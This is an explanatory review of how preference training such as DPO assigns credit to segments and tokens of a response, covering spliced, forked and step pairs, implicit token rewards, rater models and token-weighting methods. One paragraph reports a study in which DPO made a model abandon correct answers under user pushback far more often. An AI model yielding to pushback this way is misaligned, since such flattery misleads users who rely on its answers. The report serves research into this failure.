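# Segment-level preferences and partial-response edits: do they assign credit to the right part of a response?

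## What is a segment-level preference, and what would correct credit be?

Preference training is a common stage in turning a language model into an assistant. It begins after the model has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, label the better one in each pair, and adjust the model to favour the better responses over the worse ones. The label covers the whole response, which may be hundreds of words long.

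A segment-level preference is a judgment that one stretch of text is better than another at the same place in a response, such as one version of a sentence over another or one line of a calculation over another. Researchers build training pairs from these judgments in the hope that the model will change where it needed to change and stay the same elsewhere. To assess whether it does, we need to know something about how the training works and define the credit a segment deserves.

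### From comparisons to a training signal

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prefix at any point in a response is the prompt plus everything written before that point. Given a prefix, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software draws one, appends it and repeats. In reinforcement learning (training by reward), a policy is a rule that gives probabilities to actions in each situation. The model in training is therefore a policy whose actions are tokens. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum with one term per token.

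Turning comparisons into a training signal requires some assumption about where the labels come from. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and that the chance of a rater preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

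Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A lead of 2 gives about 88%.

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate reward model to the labels and then trains the policy to earn high reward. It also charges the policy a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting away from a reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the reward model. The best policy for that objective has a known form, and solving it for the reward gives $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), here for a single pair:

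$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The policy $\pi_\theta$ has trainable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The log-ratio $h(y)$ is zero when the policy and the reference model give a response the same probability, and positive when the policy gives it a higher one. Training lowers the loss by raising the chosen response's log-ratio relative to the rejected one's.

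DPO is still in use. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes training the 70-billion-parameter version first on a fixed set of pairs and then on responses it had freshly sampled. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the standard setting as a sum of log-probabilities over the response's tokens, with the reference log-probabilities computed once before the first update. A variant for the OLMo models divides each response's log-ratio by its length, but each response still enters the loss as one number.

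### Why one label leaves credit open

If a comparison uses only each response's total score, the label constrains only the totals. Suppose a three-step response deserves a score 2 points below its rival's. The shortfall could come entirely from step two, or half from step one and half from step three, and the label would be the same. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about simulated robots, where a model that learns from comparisons of whole movements can rank the movements well and still divide the score among the individual actions in many ways, all equally consistent with the data.

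The harm is easiest to see when a good response contains a bad choice. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) follows GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, through a mathematics problem that it initially had a 31% chance of solving. One lucky token made success likely, and a later one put it at risk again. If this solution were the chosen response in an ordinary preference pair, training would reinforce both tokens. It would reinforce the harmful one especially strongly, because the model had given it a probability of only 0.12. The reverse happens with rejected responses. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026), on models that describe images, notes that invented content is often a small part of an otherwise faithful answer, so penalizing the whole answer mostly penalizes faithful text.

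Whole-response labels can also teach a model differences that nobody meant to label. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that the rate at which the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back rose from 12% to 32% during the DPO stage, although the pairs contained no overt example of this behaviour. In about half of the data, a large model had written every chosen response and a small, much less sycophantic model had written every rejected one. Training on that half alone gave a rate of 35%, and swapping its labels gave 0.6%. The signal was spread thinly over the whole data set, so this is a different problem from misjudging a single token, but it is still a reason to want pairs whose responses differ less.

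None of this proves that whole-response training fails. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) describes DPO as treating the entire response as a single action, and acknowledges that methods this coarse often perform well. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna et al., 2024) derives a token-by-token interpretation of the same loss. But without a definition of correct credit, we can't tell whether any method assigns it.

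### Value, advantage and correct credit

Take the prompt "17 × 6" and suppose the model responds:

> 10 × 6 = 60. 7 × 6 = 41. 60 + 41 = 101.

The answer should be 102. Let the reward be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, paid at the end.

The value of a prefix is the expected final reward if the policy continues from there. With a reward of 1 or 0, that is simply the chance of ending up right. The advantage of a segment is its effect on the value: value after it minus value before it. In symbols, for a segment $a$ written after a prefix $s$,

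$$A(s,a) = V(s + a) - V(s)$$

where $s + a$ is the prefix with the segment appended. The formula is this short because appending text has only one possible outcome, a longer prefix, and because no reward arrives midway. For the last segment, the value afterwards is just the reward. Since $V(s)$ already averages over everything the policy might write next, the advantage compares the segment with what the policy would have written on average.

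With illustrative values, the example looks like this:

| Point in the response | Value | Credit of the segment just written |
|---|---|---|
| Start (prompt only) | 0.70 | |
| after "10 × 6 = 60." | 0.72 | +0.02 |
| after "7 × 6 = 41." | 0.05 | −0.67 |
| after "60 + 41 = 101." | 0 | −0.05 |

The credits sum to −0.70, which is the final result (0) minus the result expected at the start (0.70). Credits always sum to this difference because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. Had the model written "42", the value would have risen to 0.97 and the step's credit would have been +0.25. These figures are consistent if the policy writes "42" about 73% of the time at that point and "41" otherwise.

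So a segment's correct credit is how much it changes the expected result when the policy continues from there. By that standard, nearly all the blame here belongs to step two. If this response is the rejected one in an ordinary DPO pair, the loss puts the same weight on the log-probability of every token in it, including the blameless "10 × 6 = 60".

The addition in the last step is correct, yet the step gets −0.05 credit, because after "41" there was still a small chance that the model would correct the mistake, and the last step removed that chance. Credit in this sense measures a step's effect on the chance of success, which usually but not always matches whether the step is correct. Credit also tends to be concentrated in a few steps. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most reasoning steps barely changed the chance of success.

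### Credit depends on the policy

A much stronger model continuing from "7 × 6 = 41" would probably recheck the line and reach 102 anyway, so the value would hardly fall and the error's credit would be close to zero. The same error would also get a credit near zero with a model that is very bad at arithmetic, because that model's chances of reaching 102 would be poor both before and after the error.

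Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) describe this in *Rewarding Progress*. They also score a step by the change in the chance of a correct answer, and they note that a very capable policy can finish the problem from good and bad steps alike, so its scores are useless for telling them apart. They therefore recommend measuring progress with a different policy from the one in training, chosen because its success rates do separate the steps. Their advice concerns which signal speeds up learning, and it does not change what a segment contributed when the policy in training was writing.

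Because credit depends on the policy, a segment can also deserve negative credit without being wrong. In one example from the *Phi-4 Technical Report*, the model could clear the fractions in an equation by multiplying through by each denominator or by cross-multiplying. Both methods are valid, but this model got the right answer more reliably after cross-multiplying. Training for better results should therefore favour cross-multiplying, even though a teacher marking the work would see no error in either method.

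*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, argues that "credit" means little until one states what the segment is compared with, what continues the response afterwards, and how the result is checked. In the arithmetic example, the segment is compared with the policy's own average, the policy in training writes the continuation, and the check is whether the final answer equals 102. The credit for "41" is −0.67 under this comparison, but it would be −0.92 if "41" were compared with "42" instead.

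Human raters may also have a different quantity in mind. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) contrasts two accounts of how people compare stretches of behaviour. They may compare the reward collected within each stretch, or how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones. In a setting like text, where each action has only one possible outcome, the two accounts agree when both stretches begin at the same point and run to the end, as two full responses to one prompt do. Two isolated steps do not reach the end, so one rater may choose the step that looks tidier and another the step more likely to lead to a good answer.

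Matters of taste have no correct answer, like 102, to check against. The value of a half-written summary is therefore the judgment we expect a particular reader or group of readers to make of the finished one. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) had annotators compare long answers and highlight the passages they liked or disliked. Agreement on which answer was better was moderate (0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but agreement on the exact passages was negligible. The annotators did not have to mark everything, so some might well have agreed with highlights they hadn't made themselves. Even so, the definition of credit applies to style only if we specify whose judgment counts.

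### Three kinds of pair

There are three ways to turn the faulty line into a training pair. In each, the chosen side has "42" where the rejected side has "41". They differ in how they treat the ending, the text after that point.

| Kind of pair | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Spliced pair | 10 × 6 = 60. 7 × 6 = **42**. 60 + 41 = 101. | 10 × 6 = 60. 7 × 6 = **41**. 60 + 41 = 101. |
| Forked pair | 10 × 6 = 60. **7 × 6 = 42. 60 + 42 = 102.** | 10 × 6 = 60. **7 × 6 = 41. 60 + 41 = 101.** |
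| Step pair, after "10 × 6 = 60. 7 × 6 =" | **42** | **41** |

A spliced pair replaces one segment and keeps the old ending. This makes the difference between the two responses as small as possible, but in this example the chosen response now computes 42 and then adds 41. Both responses end in 101 and earn a reward of 0. On the values above, the correct credit is +0.25 for the chosen response's step two and −0.97 for its ending. Splicing does less damage when the parts of a response depend less on one another, as in a description of a picture. *RLHF-V* (2023) had annotators correct invented details in such descriptions and paired the corrected text with the original. CH-Wang and colleagues did something similar with their highlighted passages. A model rewrote one disliked passage at a time, from left to right, and each version formed a pair with the one before it. This produced 1,303 edits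 from 277 responses. The model could also adjust neighbouring words so that the text still read well, so these pairs can differ slightly outside the rewritten passage, unlike a pure splice.

In a forked pair, the two versions share a prefix and diverge from a selected point. Both can be coherent, and here the chosen version reaches 102. However, the label again covers everything after the fork, the additions as well as the multiplication. *Step-Controlled DPO* (2024) builds such pairs for mathematics by keeping the early steps of a solution and sampling the rejected continuation at a higher temperature, which makes the model's choices more random and errors more likely.

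A step pair leaves out the ending and compares only two candidates for the next step. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes an earlier method, Step-DPO, which starts from a run of correct steps and trains the model to raise the probability of a correct next step and lower that of an incorrect one. The Phi-4 developers compared single tokens. They searched solutions for points where one token sharply changed the chance of success, then paired a token that raised it with one that lowered it. This comes closest to the definition of credit above, because measured changes in value determine which token is preferred.

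Editing can also produce step pairs. In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) have the model itself corrupt around ten tokens of a correct step, for instance by adding a miscalculation. They then compare the correct and corrupted steps after the same correct prefix. Nothing follows either step, so the edit can't contradict later text from the original response.

Span labels differ from all of these, though they often come first. A reader who highlights "41" and marks it as wrong has located the error but hasn't written a second version to compare with the original. A developer can use the label to weight those tokens differently in training, or create a pair by having a person or a model write a replacement.

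## What can a comparison of whole responses reveal about their parts?

Edited and forked pairs take extra work to produce, and developers already have large collections of ordinary preference pairs. If training on ordinary pairs were enough to work out which tokens deserve credit, developers would have little reason to produce any other kind. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues argue that DPO already does this in part, because the trained model implies a score for every token even though each label covers a whole response. Their mathematics is sound, but there is little evidence that the scores credit the right tokens.

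### A score for every token

The derivation treats each prefix $s$ as a situation and each token $a$ as an action that leads to the longer prefix $s + a$. Suppose each token has a reward $r(s,a)$, and raters compare responses by total reward, following the Bradley-Terry formula. The arithmetic example fits this description, with a reward of zero for every token except the last.

As before, the policy pays a penalty for drifting from the reference model, here $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ per token. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most that any policy can expect to collect from $s$ onwards, counting rewards minus penalties. It is zero once the response is finished. A Bellman equation expresses the worth of an action as its immediate payoff plus the value of the situation it leads to:

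$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) + V^*(s+a)$$

The middle term is the part of the penalty that depends on the reference model. For this kind of objective, the best policy has a known form:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $\beta \log \pi^*(a \mid s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. Substituting the Bellman equation for $Q^*$ and moving the reference term to the left gives

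$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s+a) - V^*(s)$$

Anyone with both models can compute the left side for any token. The right side is the token's reward plus the change in value, which nearly matches the previous section's definition of credit.

Now add this up over a response. As with the credits in the previous section, the intermediate values cancel, so the sum telescopes:

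$$\sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = \sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - V^*(\text{prompt})$$

Two responses to the same prompt share the last term, so it cancels when we subtract one sum from the other. This leaves the difference in total reward, and putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the ordinary DPO loss. The derivation therefore doesn't change the training procedure and only adds an interpretation of the trained model.

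The match with our definition of credit is not exact, because $V^*$ assumes that the best policy writes the rest of the response, whereas $V$ assumed the policy in training. The difference can matter a lot. With a final reward of 1 or 0, the formulas above reduce to $V^*(s) = \beta \log(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta})$, where $p$ is the reference model's chance of success from $s$. Using the earlier illustrative values for $p$:

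| Step | Credit as defined earlier | Ideal DPO score, β = 1 | Ideal DPO score, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 6 = 60. | +0.02 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| 7 × 6 = 41. | −0.67 | −0.72 | −0.27 |
| 60 + 41 = 101. | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.70 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, one of the settings in *From r to Q*, the penalty is so weak relative to the reward that the best policy would recover from "41" about 99.9% of the time. The multiplication error then does little harm, so most of the blame falls on the last step, where this response failed to recover. Even perfectly trained DPO scores would therefore measure credit under a policy other than the one that wrote the response.

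### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Many different token rewards can produce the same preferences. Potential-based shaping, for example, adds $\Phi(s+a) - \Phi(s)$ to each token's reward, where $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each prefix. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this leaves the best policy the same. In the arithmetic example, the original rewards for the three steps are 0, 0, 0 in the wrong response and 0, 0, 1 in a correct one that writes "42" and "102". If we set $\Phi$ to the earlier values, and to zero at the end, the rewards become +0.02, −0.67, −0.05 for the wrong response and +0.02, +0.25, +0.03 for the correct one. The totals are now −0.70 and +0.30, but the correct response still leads by 1.

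This ambiguity is harmless. It doesn't change the DPO scores, because shaping subtracts from the change in $V^*$ the same amount it adds to a token's reward. In principle, whole-response labels can settle token credit, because unlimited comparisons among all possible responses to a prompt would determine every token's score. The comparisons would fix each response's total reward up to a shared constant. Those totals would fix the best policy's probability for each response, and those probabilities would fix the probability of each next token.

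Real data sets contain a tiny fraction of the possible responses, and this creates a more serious ambiguity. For each pair, the loss depends only on the difference between two sums of log-ratios. Suppose training has to open a gap of 2 between the correct response and the wrong one. Here are two policies that do it:

| | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "42" after "7 × 6 =" | 73% | 95% | 73% |
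| Chance of "41" after "7 × 6 =" | 27% | 5% | 27% |
| Chance of "60 + 41 = 101" after "41" | 90% | 90% | 12% |
| Gap between the log-ratios | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Policy A has learned to multiply, while Policy B makes the multiplication error as often as before and is only less likely to write the ending that followed it. The probability removed from that ending may have gone to corrections or to other wrong sums, and the pair doesn't determine which. Both policies have the same loss on this pair, but they assign credit to different parts of the response and will behave differently.

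Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, describe the same problem for a method that trains policies on comparisons of short stretches of behaviour. They rewrite their loss as a logistic regression with one unknown for each situation and action pair. Each comparison constrains only one weighted sum of those unknowns, so with limited data many policies reach the same minimum loss. Some of these policies put high probability on actions absent from the data.

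More varied pairs help training assign credit to the right part of a response. If "7 × 6 = 41" appears in many rejected responses with different endings, lowering the probability of "41" fits all of those pairs, while Policy B would need a separate adjustment for each ending. Developers can also supply the missing information from another source. *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024), for example, weights each sentence's log-ratios with scores from GPT-4. With plain DPO, credit assignment depends on the data and on how the network generalizes, so it has to be measured.

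### Do the scores find the errors?

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then hand-edited a correct summary of a post about a job offer, raising the salary from 38k to 250k and changing an entry-level position to a management one. When they coloured each token by its DPO score, the false details stood out and the other tokens' scores stayed similar. The second error stood out even though it came after the first. An appendix shows two more altered summaries, in which the wrong tokens were a runner's "busted knee" and an "iPhone" in a question about video cameras.

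This shows that DPO scores can be local, but not how often they are. We can't estimate how often the scores miss errors or flag correct text from three examples picked by the people proposing the interpretation. The errors also contradict the post directly, which probably makes them easier to find than a mistake the model would make itself, such as "7 × 6 = 41". Rafailov and colleagues did not compare the scores with a simpler signal, such as how improbable each token was before DPO. They call the result qualitative and ask for a larger study.

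Another figure, in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), suggests the opposite. A DPO model gives nearly uniform scores across one pair of responses. It gives lower scores to a few wrong tokens, including a wrong "13", but misses subtler differences. This is also a single example, and the paper uses it to support a competing method.

Better evidence comes from ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or recognize that there isn't one. Its F1 score, out of 100, balances success on flawed and correct solutions. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), a DPO-trained model averaged 23.2 when the evaluation scored each step by the log-ratio of everything up to that point, and 27.8 when it used only the tokens in the step itself. The second method is closer to the token-level theory, in which a step's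 own log-ratio measures its credit, so the improvement is mildly encouraging, though 27.8 is still a low score.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports a much higher average, 43.2, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO. Much of the gap comes from the grade-school subset, where the model scored 72.1. The evaluation also used that subset to choose each model's scoring rule and threshold. On the other three subsets the average is about 34, compared with about 26 for the step-only scores in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*. Both papers propose competing methods, which creates some incentive to make DPO look weak, but both report that its scores are a poor guide to errors in harder mathematics.

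The scores also change during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the tokens with the largest scores, positive or negative, and found limited overlap between the top fifth partway through training and the top fifth at the end. The credit assigned to tokens at one checkpoint may therefore be quite different at a later one.

Part of the trouble may be that the scores depend on wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of scoring a response: by its log-ratio, as in DPO, and with a separate scoring layer added to the same language model. They trained both on the same pairs, using six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The log-ratio versions were worse at ranking responses that had been paraphrased or translated, though they did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. The theoretical analysis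 suggests this is because raising the log-ratio of one response can leave the log-ratio of a differently worded response with the same meaning unchanged, or even lower it. These experiments ranked whole responses and did not look for errors, but if the finding carries over, lowering the score of "7 × 6 = 41" might not lower the score of "six sevens are 41".

Razin and colleagues also trained a model to distinguish valid from invalid Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point once. The model ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly by log-ratio but could not generate a single valid cycle. So a model can rank nearly every pair correctly without having moved enough probability to the tokens that would produce a good response.

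Log-ratios can be well localized when the two policies differ by something more specific than a preference label. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with and without a detail about the user in its prompt, such as a preference for mornings. The log-ratios were concentrated on the tokens related to that detail. But the model was given the relevant detail in the prompt, whereas DPO has to infer what matters from thousands of preference labels on whole responses.

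### What a shared prefix adds

When two responses share a prefix and then diverge, the shared tokens have identical log-ratios, which cancel, as do any rewards earned before the split. The comparison then depends only on the two continuations. If the responses are written independently, one may win because its opening is better, and its later steps share the credit.

In the arithmetic example, let the split come just before "42" or "41". The correct response leads by 1.00 in final reward. From the earlier values, 0.92 of this lead comes from the choice of number (+0.25 against −0.67) and 0.08 from the endings (+0.03 against −0.05). A forked pair gives only the total. A step pair whose label reflects value isolates the 0.92, because the value of the shared prefix drops out:

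$$A(s,a_1) - A(s,a_2) = V(s+a_1) - V(s+a_2)$$

To label the pair correctly, we need to know which step leads to better results, but not how promising the prefix was.

There is a catch in using DPO on step pairs. The derivation assumed that both responses run to the end, where $V^*$ is zero. If we stop after a step, the telescoped sum keeps the value of the point it has reached:

$$\sum_{t \in \text{step}} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = \sum_{t \in \text{step}} r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(\text{after}) - V^*(\text{before})$$

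The loss is then appropriate only if raters consider where the step leads. Neither "42" nor "41" earns any reward when it is written, so a rater who counted only the reward inside the step would have no reason to prefer either. Whether training on step pairs assigns credit correctly therefore depends partly on what raters judge.

### What people judge when they compare segments

Most early work on learning from segments assumed that people judge a segment by its partial return, the reward collected within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge instead by regret, which is how far the segment's decisions fall short of the best available ones. In one of their examples, one car speeds towards a wall and another escapes a crash but scrapes the wall. Partial return favours the first car because it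 hasn't hit anything yet, while regret favours the second. When each action has only one possible outcome, as in text, a segment's regret is the value before it, minus its rewards, minus the value after it. Apart from the drift penalty, this is the right side of the last equation with its sign reversed. Using DPO on step pairs therefore amounts to assuming that raters judge by regret.

Knox and colleagues tested which account fits people better by teaching volunteers a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid, with known costs for each road surface and large rewards or losses at the end. They collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Random guessing would give a prediction loss of 0.69. Partial return reduced it to 0.62 and regret to 0.57. In theory, unlimited comparisons are also enough to determine the best behaviour under regret, but they may not be under partial return, for example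 when tasks vary in length.

The experiment supports regret, but only by a moderate margin and in a setting very different from language. The volunteers knew exactly what each move was worth, whereas nobody knows the exact worth of a sentence in an essay. In a 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues applied the idea to language models, but they treated each complete reply in a conversation as one action and described token-by-token choice as an artificial restriction. Their evidence therefore doesn't show how people compare two half-finished answers.

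Hejna and colleagues assumed that preferences follow regret. The best policy's log-probabilities are proportional to its advantages, so they could train directly on segments with a loss much like DPO's. They proved that this method finds the best policy if the assumption holds and the number of preferences is unlimited.

That condition is hard to meet because regret compares a step with the best possible choice, which raters may not know. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, point out that learning from regret goes wrong when raters hold false beliefs about what will happen next. For example, a rater might reject "20 × 6 = 120" as a first step for 17 × 6, not realizing that subtracting 3 × 6 gives the answer. Training under the regret model would treat this rejection as evidence that the step is bad. Marklund and Van Roy instead model choices by bootstrapped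 return, which is the reward within the segment plus the rater's estimate of what will follow. They prove that this makes it possible to separate the rater's goals from mistaken expectations.

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) takes a similar approach but assumes that raters estimate how well the policy they are watching will do next. This is closer to our definition of credit, which also depends on the policy that writes the rest of the response, and it doesn't require raters to imagine optimal behavior. In tests on simulated robots and a language model, the method beat an online version of DPO and two other algorithms in most settings, although segments that were too short or too long hurt performance.

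Both of these models score a segment by the value at its end, without subtracting the value at its start. This can misrank segments that start from different prefixes. A routine addition that raises the value from 0.97 to 1 would outscore a correction that raises it from 0.05 to 0.60, although the addition contributed only 0.03 and the correction 0.55. If the segments share a prefix, they have the same starting value, so leaving it out doesn't change their ranking.

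Developers may also be able to influence what raters judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) found that people followed the partial return or regret model much more closely after being trained in it, or when the screen displayed the relevant quantity. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker and less consistent effects. For one of the two models, training no longer worked when people had to apply it to a new task, possibly because of fatigue. Labels for step pairs could therefore depend on the instructions. Raters might choose one step when asked which is better written and the other when asked which is more likely to lead to a correct answer, and only the second question is about credit.

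## How do token-weighted and segment-weighted methods decide which text gets credit?

Some researchers try to improve credit assignment while keeping each preference pair as two whole responses with a single label. They multiply each token's log-ratio by a weight so that some tokens count more than others. This takes less work than editing responses, but it needs another source for the weights because the label doesn't supply them.

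### The weighted loss

Let $h_t$ be the log-ratio of a single token and $w_t$ its weight. The loss for a pair becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{t \in y_w} w_t h_t - \sum_{t \in y_l} w_t h_t\Big]\Big)$$

Training pushes on each token's log-probability in proportion to that token's weight. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary DPO. Many methods make the weights in each response average 1, which redistributes the signal without changing its total.

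For the rejected response in the arithmetic example, we can work out what good weights would look like by treating each step as one unit and sharing out the weight in proportion to blame:

| Step | Credit | Weight in DPO | Weight in proportion to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 6 = 60. | +0.02 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 × 6 = 41. | −0.67 | 1 | 2.79 |
| 60 + 41 = 101. | −0.05 | 1 | 0.21 |

The first step did slightly more good than harm, so its ideal weight is a little below zero. Most methods allow only positive weights, which can weaken an update but never reverse it. A harmful token in the chosen response therefore still becomes more likely, only more slowly. *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a weight below 1 as gradually lowering such a token's probability, but the direct effect of the paper's loss is to raise that probability.

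The usual justification for weights is that the penalty for drifting from the reference model may vary from token to token. In *Se-DPO*, a heavily weighted token has a lighter penalty and can move further, whereas in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) it has a stricter one. The algebra supports the stricter penalty. If token $t$ has penalty strength $\beta_t$, its reward under the best policy is $\beta_t h_t$ plus a term that depends on the prefix, so a stricter penalty means a larger multiplier on $h_t$. *Se-DPO* derives this equation but then weights tokens by $\beta/\beta_t$, which gets smaller as the penalty gets stricter.

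The prefix terms cause a further problem. In ordinary DPO, the leftover term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between the two responses. When the penalties vary, the two responses have different leftover terms once they diverge, so the terms no longer cancel. Zhu and colleagues drop these terms because the policy being trained doesn't affect them. That is harmless for a single pair, but a model trains on thousands of pairs, and the missing terms affect how much each pair counts. Huang and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error, but it is only tight when all the weights are close to 1. In their data, the heaviest token in a typical response has a weight of about 30, which is far too large for the limit to guarantee anything. It seems best to treat the weighted loss as a heuristic whose quality depends on its weights.

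### Where the weights come from

TDPO (token-level direct preference optimization), an early method from 2024, adds a term for how far the policy's next-token probabilities have drifted from the reference model's at each position. This term can restrain drift, but it isn't a weighting scheme and carries no information about errors. At "7 × 6 =", it measures how much the probabilities have changed, whether they now favour 42 or a wrong number. Zhu and colleagues likewise note that TDPO has no token-level reward to guide it.

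Later methods weight individual tokens. The simplest, D²PO, gives earlier tokens more weight regardless of their content. OTPO matches tokens across the two responses by the distances between their hidden states, the vectors that represent each token inside the model, and weights the tokens based on those matches. These distances can indicate that "42" and "41" play the same role but not which is right, so OTPO still relies on the preference label to determine which tokens to make more or less likely. TIS-DPO weights each token by comparing the probabilities that a better and a worse version of a model give it.

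TGDPO takes its weights from a token reward computed in advance. In principle any token-level reward would do, but Zhu and colleagues use the scores of a model that has already been through ordinary DPO. If $\hat r_t$ is that model's score for a token, the weights are

$$w_t = 1 + \alpha \hat r_t \ \text{(chosen)}, \qquad w_t = 1 - \alpha \hat r_t \ \text{(rejected)}$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that controls how much the weights vary. A token that the first model learned to favour gets more weight in a chosen response and less in a rejected one. The reward is external to the second training run, but it has the same origin as the scores in the previous section, which were poor at finding errors in harder mathematics. If the first model blamed the wrong token, the second will concentrate on it.

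### Se-DPO: weights from the model in training

*Se-DPO* does without the first model and takes its weights from the policy as it trains. The pairs are ordinary. The model writes five responses to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the best and worst become a pair, for about 60,000 pairs in all. All weights are 1 for roughly the first 4% of training, because the log-ratios start at zero and contain little information. From then on, each update has five steps:

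1. Compute every token's DPO score, $\hat r_t = \beta h_t$.
2. Compute the entropy of the reference model's next-token probabilities at that point. Entropy is low when the model strongly expects one token and high when it spreads its probability over many.
3. Feed the size of the score, without its sign, and the entropy into a very small neural network, which outputs a weight that can't be negative.
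4. Divide the weights by their average within the response.
5. Compute the weighted loss and use it to update both the policy and the small network.

The reasoning behind the two inputs is statistical. Suppose each score is the token's true reward $r^*_t$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$. We want the weighted total to be as free of noise as possible while keeping a fixed amount of signal. The best weights are then

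$$w_t \propto \frac{|r^*_t|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

If two tokens have the same true reward but one token's score has four times the noise variance, that token should get a quarter of the weight. Nobody can observe the true reward or the noise, so the method uses the current score to stand in for the reward and entropy to stand in for the noise. The small network learns how to combine them, because a simple ratio becomes unstable when entropy is close to zero.

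The reported gains are large for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are benchmarks in which a language model judges whether a response beats one from a GPT-4 model, and MT-Bench has a judge score responses out of 10. These are the results with one of the two reward models used for ranking:

| | DPO | TGDPO | Se-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 40.8% | 42.5% | 50.6% |
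| Arena-Hard, win rate | 36.2% | 40.5% | 43.3% |
| MT-Bench, score | 8.2 | 7.9 | 6.9 |

Longer answers explain only part of the AlpacaEval gain, since Se-DPO still led DPO by 47.4% to 38.2% after a correction for length. Se-DPO took about 7% longer to train than DPO in a test on a smaller model. On two smaller models, Se-DPO beat TGDPO on some benchmarks and lost on others.

The fall on MT-Bench matters more for credit assignment. With the other reward model, where the overall score also fell, Se-DPO scored above 9 in writing and the humanities but 4.5 in reasoning, 4.6 in coding and 3.9 in mathematics. *Se-DPO* doesn't give DPO's scores by subject, so we can't tell how much the weighting contributed to the low scores. Still, a single wrong token most often ruins an answer in reasoning, coding and mathematics, and we'd hope accurate credit would help most there.

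### Are the weights circular?

Self-weighting gives more weight to tokens whose probabilities have already changed a lot, so training changes them further. Whether this helps depends on whether the first changes were right. Policies A and B from the previous section fit the same pair equally well. Policy A had made "41" less likely, so weights based on its scores would concentrate on the multiplication. Policy B had made only the ending "60 + 41 = 101" less likely. Its score for the earlier "41" is zero, so nearly all the weight in the rejected response would go to the ending. Self-weighting would reinforce the credit assignment either policy had already learned, including the wrong one.

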